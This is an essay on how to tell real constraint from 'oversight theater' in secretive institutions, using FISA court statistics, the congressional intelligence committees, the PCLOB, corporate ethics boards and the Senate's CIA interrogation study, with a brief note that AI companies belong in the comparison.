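# How to Tell Real Oversight from Oversight Theater in Secretive Technical Institutions

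## Four kinds of oversight body and what theater means

Oversight means reviewing and restraining an institution from outside its chain of command. Most institutions already get a good deal of it from reporters, lawsuits, customers and voters. An intelligence agency that intercepts communications escapes most of this because its records are secret and few outsiders could understand them anyway. Legislatures and companies have therefore set up dedicated bodies whose members are allowed to inspect such institutions on everyone else's behalf. Some of these bodies change what the institution does, while others mainly reassure people, and outsiders have trouble telling them apart.

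### Why the public needs a proxy

Outside scrutiny becomes difficult when an institution is both secret and hard to understand. The people able to judge its work mostly work for it or have signed papers that forbid them to talk, and an outsider who gets hold of a stray document often cannot tell whether it matters. Neither secrecy nor technical difficulty is enough on its own to prevent scrutiny. A drinks company can keep its recipe secret, but any laboratory can still test the drink. Few people can check the load calculations for a bridge, but any engineer is allowed to, and engineers with no stake in the bridge are easy to find.

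This weakens each of the ordinary checks. Reporters need sources, who risk their jobs or prison. Courts need plaintiffs, and someone who does not know that an agency has read her mail has no reason to sue. Markets need buyers who can judge what they get. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) notes that markets tend to develop where people can easily evaluate an organization's output, and that consumers then gain real rights of inspection. It contrasts a car, which a customer or a government can inspect and even discredit in law, with a high school graduate, whom nobody can discredit so easily. Intelligence work is much more like the graduate, because outsiders cannot easily evaluate it. Voters need to know what the rules are. The American Civil Liberties Union has sued for the release of older secret surveillance rulings on the ground that people can debate such programs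 only if they know how the courts have interpreted the law.

So the public relies on a proxy, but the proxy starts out with much the same handicap, since most of what it knows comes from the institution. In *Searching for Accountability Under FISA*, the law professor Margulies (2021) describes how the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) repeatedly used superior information and personal relationships to win over the Justice Department officials who were supposed to restrain it, a problem known as regulatory capture. Congress passed a surveillance law in 1978 partly to restore the balance, but Margulies concludes that the law "is just a flow chart" without commitment in practice.

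### Overseer, constraint, theater

An overseer is a body whose stated job is to review and restrain an institution it does not run. Constraint is a change in the institution's behavior that would not have happened without the overseer.

That second definition is counterfactual. Hearings, reports and signatures count as constraint only if the institution would have acted differently without them. A change can count even when the overseer never formally refuses anything. Government lawyers at the US surveillance court, for example, sometimes withdraw an application once they learn that the judge does not intend to approve it, which is one reason the court's high approval rate is less conclusive than it seems. The change also need not be a good one, since an overseer that blocks a useful program has still constrained the institution.

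Oversight theater is an arrangement that appears to restrain an institution but constrains it little or not at all, whether or not anyone intended that. The appearance is essential, so a panel that everyone knows is a discussion club is merely weak. It becomes theater when people start citing it as a reason not to worry.

Oversight can become theater without anyone planning it, and Meyer and Rowan's article explains how. Organizations adopt offices, rules and programs partly because outsiders expect them to, and an organization without them looks negligent. Other pressures shape the daily work. Where the two conflict, the organization lets what its staff actually do diverge from its formal structure, which the article calls decoupling. One of its examples is the No Smoking sign. A building's owner needs the sign to avoid charges of negligence, and it serves that purpose whether or not anyone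 enforces it. The owner need not have lied to anybody, and may sincerely want people to stop smoking.

Inspection can expose the gap. It also insults people by publicly suggesting that they may not be competent or honest. Meyer and Rowan therefore expect such organizations to keep inspection rare and ceremonial. They also expect outsiders to cooperate, because accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments often find it less trouble to accept credentials at face value than to check them. They add that the resulting confidence is "in no way fraudulent" and may even be the most reasonable way to get good work out of people. This is a theory, illustrated mostly with schools, hospitals and businesses, and they leave its hypotheses for others to test. It makes innocent theater plausible but doesn't show how common it is.

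Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, reached a related idea by studying auditors. His book *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* asks why auditing had grown so rapidly in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, spreading from company accounts to medicine, the environment and teaching. When auditors cannot easily examine the work itself, they examine the institution's system for controlling it, which the institution builds partly to be examined. In an audit of university teaching, for example, an honest and diligent auditor may check the department's procedure for reviewing courses, the minutes of its review meetings and the signed forms, and find them all in order. The audit can lead the department to keep better minutes even though nobody has sat in on a lecture.

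Critics of this thesis asked what mechanism makes such effects persist. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) responds by modeling the audit trail, the running record people keep so that they can be checked later, as a process that shapes the organization keeping it.

Meyer and Rowan describe overseers who hardly look, while Power describes overseers who thoroughly examine the wrong thing. The second failure is harder to spot from outside because it produces so much genuine paperwork.

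### The four kinds of overseer

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISA court) rules in secret on government requests for intelligence surveillance. Congress created it in 1978 through the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The Senate's Church Committee had found that the executive branch consistently spied on people inside the country without warrants because of their political views, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) recounts. According to the court, its members are eleven federal district judges, chosen by the Chief Justice of the United States, who serve part-time for at most seven years. They see what the government submits, and they can demand more information or hold a hearing. Proceedings are normally ex parte, meaning the judge hears only the government's side. The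 judge may appoint an amicus ("friend of the court"), an outside lawyer or technical expert with a security clearance who advises the court, sometimes against the government's position. A judge can deny a request, narrow it or attach conditions, but the court has much less control over what it tells the public. Under the U.S. Code, the Director of National Intelligence, in consultation with the Attorney General, reviews the court's significant opinions for declassification and may take up to 180 days once the review has begun.

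Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The court's judges approve the program as a whole, reviewing once a year the rules for choosing targets, for limiting what agencies keep about Americans and for searching the collected data. They do not rule on each target, and the government estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025. If the judges find a defect, the government must correct it within 30 days or stop. Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), but orders already in force run until their own end dates, and the court had reportedly approved another year of collection in March. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports a calculation by the Brennan Center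 for Justice, an advocacy group, that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress renews the law, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target.

The congressional intelligence committees came out of the same scandals. The Senate set up its committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977, each by a resolution of its own chamber. The chambers' leaders choose the members from among sitting legislators. On paper, the committees have broad access. The law requires the executive branch to keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, and they can issue subpoenas, although the president may limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to a handful of congressional leaders. They question officials, mostly behind closed doors, and write reports. Each chamber has a procedure for releasing classified material over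 the president's objection, but the committees usually ask the executive branch to release it. In the spring of 2026, the Senate committee's chairman and its senior Democrat sent a letter asking for the March order on Section 702 to be published within 15 days. It was still unpublished in early December. The committees cannot halt an operation by their own vote. They can write prohibitions and spending limits into bills, but both chambers must then pass them and the president must sign them, or Congress must override a veto.

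The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reviews counterterrorism programs. Congress made it an independent agency inside the executive branch. The statute, *42 USC 2000ee*, cites the 9/11 Commission's finding that a government that takes on more power to fight terrorism needs stronger checks on that power. The president appoints a full-time chair and four other members, with Senate approval. According to a summary of the statute on the legal reference site PolicyRisk, members serve six-year terms and no more than three may belong to one party. The board also needs three members for a quorum, which mattered when the president dismissed members in 2025. The statute gives the board access to relevant executive branch records, including classified ones, and lets it interview any federal employee. It must ask the Attorney General for a subpoena to compel evidence from people outside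 the federal government. The board reports to Congress and the president and publishes what it can without disclosing classified material. It can advise an agency to end a program but cannot order it to do so.

No common statute governs corporate ethics councils. A company creates one, usually chooses the first members (outside academics, former officials, sometimes its own staff), and decides in a charter or contract what they may see and say, so councils' powers vary widely. Microsoft's internal committee on AI ethics advises the company's leadership. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, but that authority does not extend to the rest of Meta's business. Its members work through a separate legal entity funded by a trust that Meta set up. In general, a council sees what the company shows it and publishes what its terms allow. It can forbid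 something only if the company has legally bound itself to comply, rather than only promised to listen.

### Why AI companies belong in the comparison

Leading AI companies are secretive technical institutions. They hold unreleased models that outsiders cannot examine. Their staff use these models for programming and research, where no customer would notice if something went wrong. The companies also test models for dangerous abilities and largely decide for themselves which results to publish and in how much detail. The parallel with intelligence agencies is imperfect, since trade secrecy is weaker than classification and anyone can probe a model once it is on sale. But customers learn little about an unreleased model from using a released one.

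### Six checks

The same six checks apply to all of these overseers. The first tests for constraint directly, and the other five test for conditions that make constraint likely.

1. The record of changes, meaning what the institution dropped, altered or delayed because of the overseer, is the most direct evidence of whether there is any constraint at all.
2. Access is the overseer's ability to see records, systems and people without relying on the institution's own selection or summary, and it separates judging the institution from judging the institution's account of itself.
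3. Where there is adversarial counsel, a person with access to the secret material whose job is to argue against the institution's request, somebody has at least looked for the weak points before the overseer decides.
4. Publication is the release of the overseer's findings and reasons to people outside the secret, on terms the institution does not control; it tells outsiders whether they can check the overseer or have to trust it as they would otherwise have to trust the institution.
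5. A veto is the power to stop or delay an action, as distinct from advising against it, and looking for one shows what happens when the institution hears an objection and wants to go ahead anyway.
6. Tenure is the overseer's protection from being dismissed, defunded or dissolved by those it oversees, and it indicates whether the overseer could use its other powers against the institution and survive.

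## Count what the overseer changed, not what it approved

Most people who want to know whether an overseer restrains anyone start by asking how often it refuses. In the 2014 essay *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, Clarke counts 33,900 government requests to the FISA court between 1979 and 2012, of which the judges denied eleven, an approval rate of 99.97%. Most of these requests concern individual targets. The government has to show why it believes that a target is a foreign power or its agent, and the court rules on each request, separately from its yearly review of Section 702.

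### The rubber-stamp charge

A privacy group's year-by-year table, EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*, lists no rejections before 2003, when there were four. A blog post, Outside the Beltway's *Charting 33 Years’ of FISA Reports to Congress*, counts 21,914 applications from 2000 to 2012. The court denied 12 and modified 498, about 2%, and the government withdrew 26. The post concludes that the court looks like something of a rubber stamp, a charge Clarke also found in newspapers, law reviews and congressional hearings.

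An approval rate doesn't show what requests looked like when they were first submitted, and it can even miss a refusal. In 1997 the court declined to approve one application as written and let the government amend it. The government later moved to withdraw the case as moot, and EPIC's table lists zero rejections for that year. The number of applications is no more informative. Aftergood (2013), in *FISA Surveillance Applications Rose Slightly in 2012*, calculated that the year's 1,856 applications came to about five a day, and remarked that the figure "does not yield much substance" however it is broken down.

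### Two counts of the same year

The Justice Department reports to Congress every spring on the previous year's applications for electronic surveillance and physical searches. For 2025, the Justice Department (2026) lists 254 final applications and no withdrawals or denials. The court approved all 250 applications that asked for electronic surveillance and modified the proposed orders in eight of them, or about 3%.

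The same letter also gives figures from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which start from 257 proposed applications. The court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied 3 in full. It intervened in 100, or 39%.

The two counts disagree even more sharply about applications for business records, which are a separate and much rarer kind. Both counts include three of these applications in 2025. The Justice Department counted none of them as modified by the court, while the court system counted all three.

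The gap arises because the offices start counting at different points. Court rules require the government to submit a draft at least seven days before it wants a ruling. Walton (2013), then the presiding judge, described that week in letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee. A lawyer on the court's staff reads the draft, often calls the Justice Department with questions, and writes the judge an analysis that points out any weaknesses. The judge forms a preliminary view, and the staff lawyer passes it on to the government, which can then rewrite the application, ask for a hearing, file it unchanged or drop it. By the time it submits a signed final version, the government usually has a good idea of how the judge will rule.

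The Justice Department's count covers only that last step. The court system also counts changes that the court's review led to in a draft order, and it counts a draft as denied if the government abandons it after a warning. The three full denials in 2025 were probably abandoned drafts, because there were 257 drafts and 254 final applications.

Year-to-year comparisons take some care because the court system's headline totals include other powers, such as surveillance of Americans abroad. For 2024, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reports a total of 352 applications. The comparable figure is 308, the sum of three rows in its table: 40 applications for electronic surveillance only, 14 for physical searches only and 254 for both. In those rows, the court modified 64 orders and denied 15 in part, for a total of 79, or about 26%.

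The same sum for some other years gives this:

| Year | Proposed applications | Modified | Denied in part | Denied in full | Share in which the court intervened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,485 | 310 | 26 | 8 | 23% |
| 2019 | 863 | 224 | 37 | 16 | 32% |
| 2022 | 324 | 80 | 16 | 7 | 32% |
| 2023 | 329 | 71 | 13 | 1 | 26% |
| 2024 | 308 | 64 | 15 | 0 | 26% |
| 2025 | 257 | 82 | 15 | 3 | 39% |

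The 2019 row uses figures from Duff (2020), *Report of the Director of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts*, and the 2022 row uses the Administrative Office's figures for that year.

The jump in 2025 could mean that judges became stricter, that the government wrote worse drafts, or that the mix of cases changed. Outsiders can't tell which. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) cautions that surveillance statistics change with priorities, world events and technology, and that agencies often cannot disclose the reasons. It is also unclear from these figures why applications fell by more than 80% between 2016 and 2025.

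Mixing the two counting methods produces false records. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court had rejected a record number of applications in 2017, with 26 full denials and 50 partial ones, after only 21 rejections in the previous four decades or so. Most of those decades predate the court system's count, so the article appears to compare drafts with final applications. A fairer baseline is 2016, for which the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted 9 full denials and 26 partial ones across all types of application. By that measure, refusals roughly doubled in 2017.

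### What counts as a change

The court system counts an order as modified if the judge made a substantive change to what the government proposed. Its reports give four examples:

- adding a duty to report back to the court, or altering one that the government proposed
- changing the description of the target, or of the facility or property that the government wants to monitor or search
- changing the minimization procedures, which are the rules for handling information about Americans
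- shortening the time for which the permission lasts

Partial denials, where the judge approves some targets or methods and refuses others, have had their own column since 2016.

The count leaves out changes that the government makes to the application itself, even when a judge's questions prompted them. If a judge doubts that the evidence is strong enough and the government adds more facts, the count excludes the case unless the proposed order also changes. In its first report, for the second half of 2015, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts noted that an earlier figure from Walton had included such cases. The 39% for 2025 therefore probably understates how often the court's review changed something.

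The count can also make the court look stricter than it is, because it gives every modification the same weight. Requiring an extra progress report counts as much as cutting the surveillance period in half. The problem is worst for Section 702, where the government seeks approval for the whole program through documents called certifications. It submitted three in 2023, and the court modified all of them, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. They add three to the year's total of modifications, whether the changes were trivial or affected the collection of a huge number of people's messages.

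Not every change restrains the government, either. EPIC's notes on 1980 mention a single modification, in which the court authorized something the government had not requested. Some changes are also overturned on appeal. In 2002 the government appealed two orders that the court had approved only with modifications. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review reversed the parts the government had challenged and told the court to grant the applications as submitted.

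The largest gap in these counts is that they don't show whether the facts officials swore to are correct. Judges can question a draft closely and still have no way of knowing. The table lists an application that rests on a false statement as granted or modified, like any other.

### Two courts with perfect scores

A court's approval of final applications reveals little about its oversight. Suppose two agencies answer to different courts, and each drafts 100 surveillance requests.

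Suppose an agency sends 100 draft applications to each of two courts. The judge on the first court reads them all. She accepts 60 as written, narrows 30, and warns the agency that she will not sign the other ten. The agency drops those ten and files the rest, and she approves all 90. The judge on the second court signs all 100 without reading them. Both courts can truthfully report that they approved 100% of final applications. The difference shows up in the drafts, where the first judge intervened in 40% and the second in none.

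A year later, the first agency has learned what its judge will accept. It no longer drafts the ten hopeless requests, and it writes the 30 doubtful ones narrowly from the start. The judge reads the 90 drafts she receives as closely as before and finds nothing to change. Her intervention rate is now zero, the same as the judge who reads nothing. Yet she constrains the agency as much as she did the year before, because the ten operations still don't happen and the 30 are still narrower than the agency would like.

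A high intervention rate is decent evidence that an overseer is doing something, but a low rate is only weak evidence that it is doing nothing. Interpreting a low rate requires knowing what the institution would have asked for without the overseer. Published totals don't show this, though early drafts or the recollections of former government lawyers might.

### Why applicants rarely ask for what they won't get

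Clarke's defense of the court's statistics rests mainly on this kind of anticipation. Applications take time and money and put the government's reputation at risk, and government lawyers don't like losing before judges they will soon face again. After tens of thousands of requests they also know the court very well, and in doubtful cases the judge signals the likely answer in advance. A sensible agency therefore files almost nothing it expects to lose. Two sides in an ordinary lawsuit who can both foresee the result have a reason to settle, but an agency that wants a warrant has nobody to settle with, so it either files a request that will succeed or doesn't file.

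If Clarke is right, other proceedings in which the judge hears only one side should have similarly high approval rates, and they do. Between 1968 and 2012, courts approved 99.93% of 50,419 requests for wiretaps in criminal investigations. In the year to September 2008, they approved 760 of 763 requests for delayed-notice warrants, which let the police search a place and tell the owner later. Outside law enforcement, the rates are lower but still high. Connecticut judges approved 90% of one-sided requests for restraining orders in domestic abuse cases, and the patent office agreed to 92% of requests to reexamine a patent. Clarke admits that the last two comparisons are looser because the other side can get a hearing later.

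The comparison also counts against a rival explanation. James Carr, a former FISA court judge, argued that the government wins so often because the law sets a low standard of proof. Clarke replies that courts grant delayed-notice warrants and criminal wiretaps about as often, even though both require more justification.

The argument can't show that the court is strict. An agency can win nearly every time either because a demanding judge leads it to file only good requests or because a passive judge approves anything. Clarke grants that all these one-sided proceedings might be rubber stamps, but says that critics should then argue about one-sided hearings in general. However, evidence from criminal wiretaps usually ends up at a trial, where the defendant can ask the judge to exclude it, and foreign intelligence surveillance mostly lacks this later check. Two systems with the same approval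 rate can therefore offer quite different protection.

### The judges' defense and the critics' reply

The judges prefer to point to the changes they make. Walton wrote to the Senate committee in October 2013 that the court's questions or actions had led to "substantive changes" in 24.4% of matters over the previous three months, either to the information the government provided or to the permission it received. Texas Public Radio (2013) read the letter as the court saying it was not "a potted plant". EPIC's table, which uses the Justice Department's figures for that year, lists only 34 modifications among 1,588 electronic surveillance applications, about 2%.

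James Boasberg, who sat on the court from 2014 to 2021, made much the same case at a privacy conference in March 2026. He denied that the court was a rubber stamp and said that judges require changes to about 20% of applications before approving them (MLex, 2026). He said they ask, for example, how the government knows that the target will be using a particular computer "as opposed to his wife". The 20% figure fits the table above for 2023 and 2024 if one counts only modifications, but it is well below the 32% for 2025.

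One reply from critics is that if judges change a quarter of applications, three quarters still go through as written. Lin (2015), in *On the FISA Court and "Rubber Stamping"*, acknowledges this but notes that 76% is still "a far cry" from 99%. These percentages are weak evidence either way, because nobody knows how many of the applications should have been changed.

Informal dealings between the court and the government leave outsiders little to check. Walton wrote in his letters that court staff may meet government lawyers as often as two or three times a week. Some complain that this is too close, and Texas Public Radio observed that it could look like working "hand in glove". But a court can hardly correct drafts without talking to the people who write them, and the same meetings could be used to tighten an application or to approve it with little scrutiny. Walton conceded that it "can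 be a judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it.

The court itself supplies the figures used to defend it, so they should be treated with some caution but not dismissed. Once people judge an overseer by how many changes it makes, it can easily make more. A judge who added a routine reporting duty to every order would have an intervention rate of 100% without restraining anybody much.

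Counting modifications can't answer the most serious objection, which is that a court can review requests carefully and still know very little about what agents do once they have permission. The ABA Journal's *Surveillance court chief says it must rely on government* reports that Walton told *The Washington Post* in August 2013, between his two letters, that the court "is forced to rely upon the accuracy of the information" the government provides and lacks the capacity to investigate violations. EFF, a digital rights group, called this worse than rubber-stamping, because officials had been reassuring the public that the court was watching for abuses.

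### Better measures

Four other measures get closer to constraint than an approval rate does, and they work for any overseer that keeps records.

Requests withdrawn after an objection are the closest thing to a visible refusal. The timing matters because an agency may also drop a request when it loses interest in a target. Duff's report for 2019 has two cases in which the court's influence is unusually clear. After the court told the government that it was considering appointing an outside adviser on a new legal question, the government abandoned one application and rewrote the other so that the question no longer arose.

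How much the overseer changed the institution's conduct is the most important measure and the hardest to get, because it requires comparing what the institution did before and after the overseer acted. Nakashima (2021) reported that the FISA court had let the FBI keep using its Section 702 powers in November 2020, despite finding that the bureau had repeatedly broken the privacy rules for searching the collected messages. Boasberg, then the presiding judge, reasoned that the violations had occurred before the FBI improved its search system and its training. A count of approvals would show only that the court approved. An outsider would also want to know whether improper searches became rarer afterward, and whether the FBI would have made those improvements without the court.

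Another measure is the share of known violations that the overseer found itself. The FISA court's rules require the government to report its own violations immediately, and the court depends heavily on those reports. As Vice's *The NSA's 12-Year Struggle to Follow the Law* puts it, the National Security Agency, which does much of the government's electronic eavesdropping, "gets to police itself". When nearly every known violation comes from the institution's own reports, the total depends on how candid the institution is as well as how it behaves. An agency that stopped looking for its mistakes would seem to improve. If an inspector keeps finding violations that the agency missed or kept quiet about, that reflects badly on the agency but is good evidence that the inspector is really looking.

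Time to remedy is the time the institution takes to tell the overseer about a problem plus the time it then takes to fix it. The first part can easily be longer, and Vice quotes a complaint that the government "too often" fails to notify the court promptly. The second part should be easy to work out from the court's files. According to Walton, the government typically sends a preliminary notice when it discovers a violation, and a final one once it knows the facts and has destroyed anything it collected without permission. The time between the two notices roughly measures how long the fix took.

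## Check what the overseer can see

FISA court judges depend on what the government tells them, as Walton admitted, and even a strict judge can't act on a fact that nobody mentions. The congressional intelligence committees have the same problem, despite their legal right to be kept "fully and currently informed." Congress borrowed that phrase from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. According to the Belfer Center's *Confrontation or Collaboration?*, Congress now takes it to mean that agencies should volunteer complete, timely and detailed accounts of what they do.

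In practice, the agencies decide much of what gets reported to their overseers. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) explains that, for most intelligence work, each agency determines which of its own activities are significant enough to report, then generally has 14 days to notify the committees. That period starts only when the agency makes the determination, so it can't miss the deadline for an activity it hasn't judged significant.

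### Four grades of access

A right to information can mean several things, depending on who picks the information and who reads it.

| Grade of access | What the overseer gets | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings | A spoken account of whatever officials choose to cover | Anything they leave out, including whole programs |
| Documents on request | The records it asks for | Records it doesn't know exist |
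| Direct search | A large body of records that its own staff can search | Records that the institution held back, and anything nobody wrote down |
| Technical staff | People who can work out what the records mean | Whatever is missing from the records |

Technical staff are useful at every grade, since an engineer asks better questions even in a briefing. They come last in the table because a very good engineer still can't do much with only a slide presentation.

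### Eight leaders in a closed room

Covert action is activity meant to influence events abroad while hiding the American role. The president must approve each covert action in a document called a finding, and normally has to report it to both intelligence committees before it begins. A 1980 law lets him instead tell only eight people, known as the Gang of Eight, if he decides that extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests make this essential. They are the senior member of each party on each committee and the leaders of both parties in each chamber.

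The exception began as a way to tell Congress more than it had been told. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* recounts that it followed a failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. President Carter had told the committees nothing in advance. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that future presidents could notify a smaller group "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know."

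The eight can't do much with what they hear. Critics quoted in the same report complain that members cannot take notes, ask their lawyers for advice or discuss the matter with committee colleagues. The eight have no veto, but they can object to the president or urge the committees not to refill the fund that pays for covert action. The committees, however, can hardly cut off money for a program they haven't heard of. The law's sponsors expected the eight to decide when to tell everyone else and the committees to write procedures for this, but the committees' rules don't appear to contain any.

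Presidents have also briefed an even smaller group, the "Gang of Four," made up of the senior member of each party on each committee. This custom has no basis in statute. The Bush administration first disclosed its warrantless surveillance program only to this group, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress*. Jay Rockefeller, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, attended a briefing on the program in July 2003 and handwrote a letter to Vice President Cheney the same day. He wrote that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" (CBS News, *Dems Say They Never OK'd Spy Plan*) and complained that he could not consult staff or counsel and so felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the activities (Media Matters, 2006).

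Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, was unimpressed when Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005. He said in a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2005) that senators have significant tools for influencing the executive branch, and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools." Roberts had a point, because a senior senator can press the president in private, but Rockefeller couldn't tell what to press him about. A lawyer might have asked which statute allowed the program, and an engineer might have asked whose calls the equipment picked up.

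Congress tightened the rules in 2010. The president must now give written reasons for limiting notice of a covert action, and after 180 days he must either let all committee members see the finding or explain why he still won't. The House had wanted the committees, rather than the president, to decide when to restrict a briefing, but it gave way after the administration threatened a veto.

### The interrogation study

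After the September 11 attacks, the CIA held terrorism suspects in secret prisons abroad and used brutal methods to question them. The Senate Intelligence Committee examined the program with three different levels of access, and the program looked worse each time.

The CIA started its detention and interrogation program in 2002, but for four years it briefed only the committee's chairman and vice chairman. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee from 2009, told the Senate in a speech, *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report* (Feinstein, 2014), that the other members heard about the program in September 2006, hours before President Bush announced it to the public. Even the legislators who attended the early briefings disagreed about them. Lester (2012) reports in *When Should Secrets Stay Secret?* that they had received different amounts of detail and weren't sure whether the interrogations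 had already begun.

In December 2007 the committee learned from a newspaper that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of some early interrogations. Michael Hayden, then the agency's director, replied that written cables from the prisons were "a more than adequate representation" of the tapes, and offered to let the committee read them. Two staff members read the cables over many months of nights and weekends, and by early 2009 they had found that the interrogations were far harsher than the CIA had described.

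The committee then voted 14 to 1 for a full review and asked for the records themselves to be delivered to its own offices, as in earlier investigations. Leon Panetta, the new CIA director, proposed instead that the committee's staff work in a secure building in northern Virginia, on computers that the CIA would supply and maintain. Feinstein and the committee's senior Republican agreed in an exchange of letters. Under those terms, the only CIA personnel who could enter the committee's part of the network were computer technicians, and they could not share what they saw there.

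The CIA hired outside contractors to read each document several times before the committee's staff could see it. The staff received 6.2 million pages in total, with no index and in no order. The CIA provided a search tool at the staff's request. The staff also regularly printed or copied important documents, which later proved useful.

In May 2010, Senate Intelligence Committee staff noticed that documents were missing. CIA personnel first denied removing anything, then blamed the technicians, and then said the White House had ordered it, which the White House denied. Feinstein learned that the CIA had withdrawn about 870 documents or pages in February and roughly 50 more in May. The agency apologized and promised to stop.

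Sometime that year, the search tool also turned up drafts of an internal study, later known as the Panetta review, in which CIA employees had summarized the same records for their director. Feinstein said the drafts acknowledged serious wrongdoing. The CIA considered them privileged and outside what it had agreed to provide, and most later disappeared from the staff's computers. In June 2013 the agency formally disputed parts of the committee's finished study, including some points that Feinstein said the agency's own reviewers had accepted. The staff took a printed portion of the review to a safe in the Senate.

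CIA lawyers began to suspect that the committee had the drafts. Between 9 and 12 January 2014 they had technicians look through the committee's drive three times, according to the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014). The technicians could do this because they ran the system. The agency's acting general counsel then reported the Senate staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes. Feinstein said the acting general counsel had been the chief lawyer of the unit that ran the interrogation program, and that his name appeared more than 1,600 times in the study.

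Feinstein sent the CIA's director, John Brennan, twelve questions about the search, and he had answered none of them by her speech in March. The agency's own inspector general, who by law had access to its staff and records, established what had happened. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014) concluded that two lawyers and three technicians had improperly entered the committee's drives or caused others to do so. It also found that the accusation against the Senate staff rested on inaccurate information, and that the three technicians had shown "a lack of candor" in interviews. Security officers had run a keyword search through all the emails of the committee's majority staff on the network and had read some of them, unaware that Brennan had already ordered a halt to the agency's inquiries. PBS reported that Brennan apologized to the committee's leaders.

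A second inquiry reached a much milder conclusion. Brennan appointed a five-person board, chaired by former senator Evan Bayh, that included three senior career CIA officers. In statements published by the CIA (2015), the board found that the five employees had "acted reasonably" while investigating a possible security breach, and recommended no discipline. It said there had been no formal agreement, or even a clear common understanding, about how to handle such a case. The inspector general had found a common understanding based on the letters, although nobody had signed a memorandum. Every login screen had also warned the staff to expect no privacy.

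The inspector general's version seems more convincing because it fits the letters and comes from an office with less reason to favor the committee. But even if the board was right, the committee had spent nearly five years investigating an agency on that agency's computers without a clear rule to keep the agency out. The board's first recommendation was to put such rules in writing at the start.

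In December 2014 the committee released a summary of about 500 pages. The committee concluded that the CIA had given inaccurate information to the White House, Congress, the Justice Department and its own inspector general, according to MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014). The full study, more than 6,700 pages, stayed classified. Feinstein explains in her foreword to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) that declassifying all of it would have significantly delayed the summary.

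Even with this much access, the staff interviewed no CIA officials for the study, because a criminal investigation was under way and the agency would not compel employees to appear. They relied instead on earlier interviews by the inspector general and on past testimony. *Multiple Principals and the (Lack of) Intelligence Oversight* (Gibson, 2017) quotes a dissent in which the committee's Republicans said that the study's "flawed analytical methodology" created a false impression that the CIA had actively misled policymakers. Interviews might have settled some of that dispute, but they would probably not have changed the finding that the prisons were harsher than the briefings had suggested, because that finding came from the CIA's own cables.

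The study also came too late to constrain the program, which had officially ended in January 2009, before the committee voted for the review. Its effect on later policy is easier to see. President Obama had limited interrogation methods by executive order, which any successor could have revoked. Feinstein's foreword called for a law to replace the order, and Congress passed one in 2015.

### A senator who knew

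An overseer can have excellent access and still be unable to correct a falsehood in public. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, testified at an open hearing on 12 March 2013. Senator Ron Wyden asked him whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden, a member of the Senate committee, knew this was wrong. The agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, but the program was classified, so he could not say so publicly.

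Wyden (2013), in *Wyden Statement Responding to Director Clapper's Statements About Collection on Americans*, says that he sent Clapper the question a day early and that his staff later gave Clapper's office a chance to amend the answer. The office let it stand in public until June, when the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about the program. *James Clapper's testimony one year later* (Contorno, 2014) recounts that Clapper at first stood by his answer, but two days later told NBC that he had replied in what he thought was "the most truthful, or least most untruthful manner." He later told the committee that he had been thinking of a different program and that his response was "clearly erroneous."

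Some blame Wyden for asking the question. Lawfare argued that it forced Clapper to break his oath of secrecy, lie, dodge, or give the secret away by asking to answer in private. Robert Turner, a national security lawyer at the University of Virginia, told Contorno much the same. Wyden replied that officials had declined to answer questions in open hearings before, and that Clapper had done so at the same hearing. This seems a good answer, because a refusal would have aroused suspicion but would not have put a false statement on the public record.

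Like Wyden, the other committee members already knew the truth, so Clapper could hardly have deceived them, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Clapper "Lie," and the Senate Intelligence Committee* points out. His answer did deceive the public, and the committee let that continue for three months. It could have announced that the hearing record contained errors without saying which ones. An outsider watching the hearing would reasonably have taken the committee's silence as a sign that Clapper's answer was true.

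### Patrols and alarms

Most congressional committees don't need to inspect agencies constantly, because other people do it for them. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the article lists reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings as examples, all of which take considerable resources. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups watch an agency and complain when something goes wrong. If a benefits office stops sending checks, for instance, its clients will soon call their representatives. A legislature that seems idle may therefore be supervising an agency with little effort.

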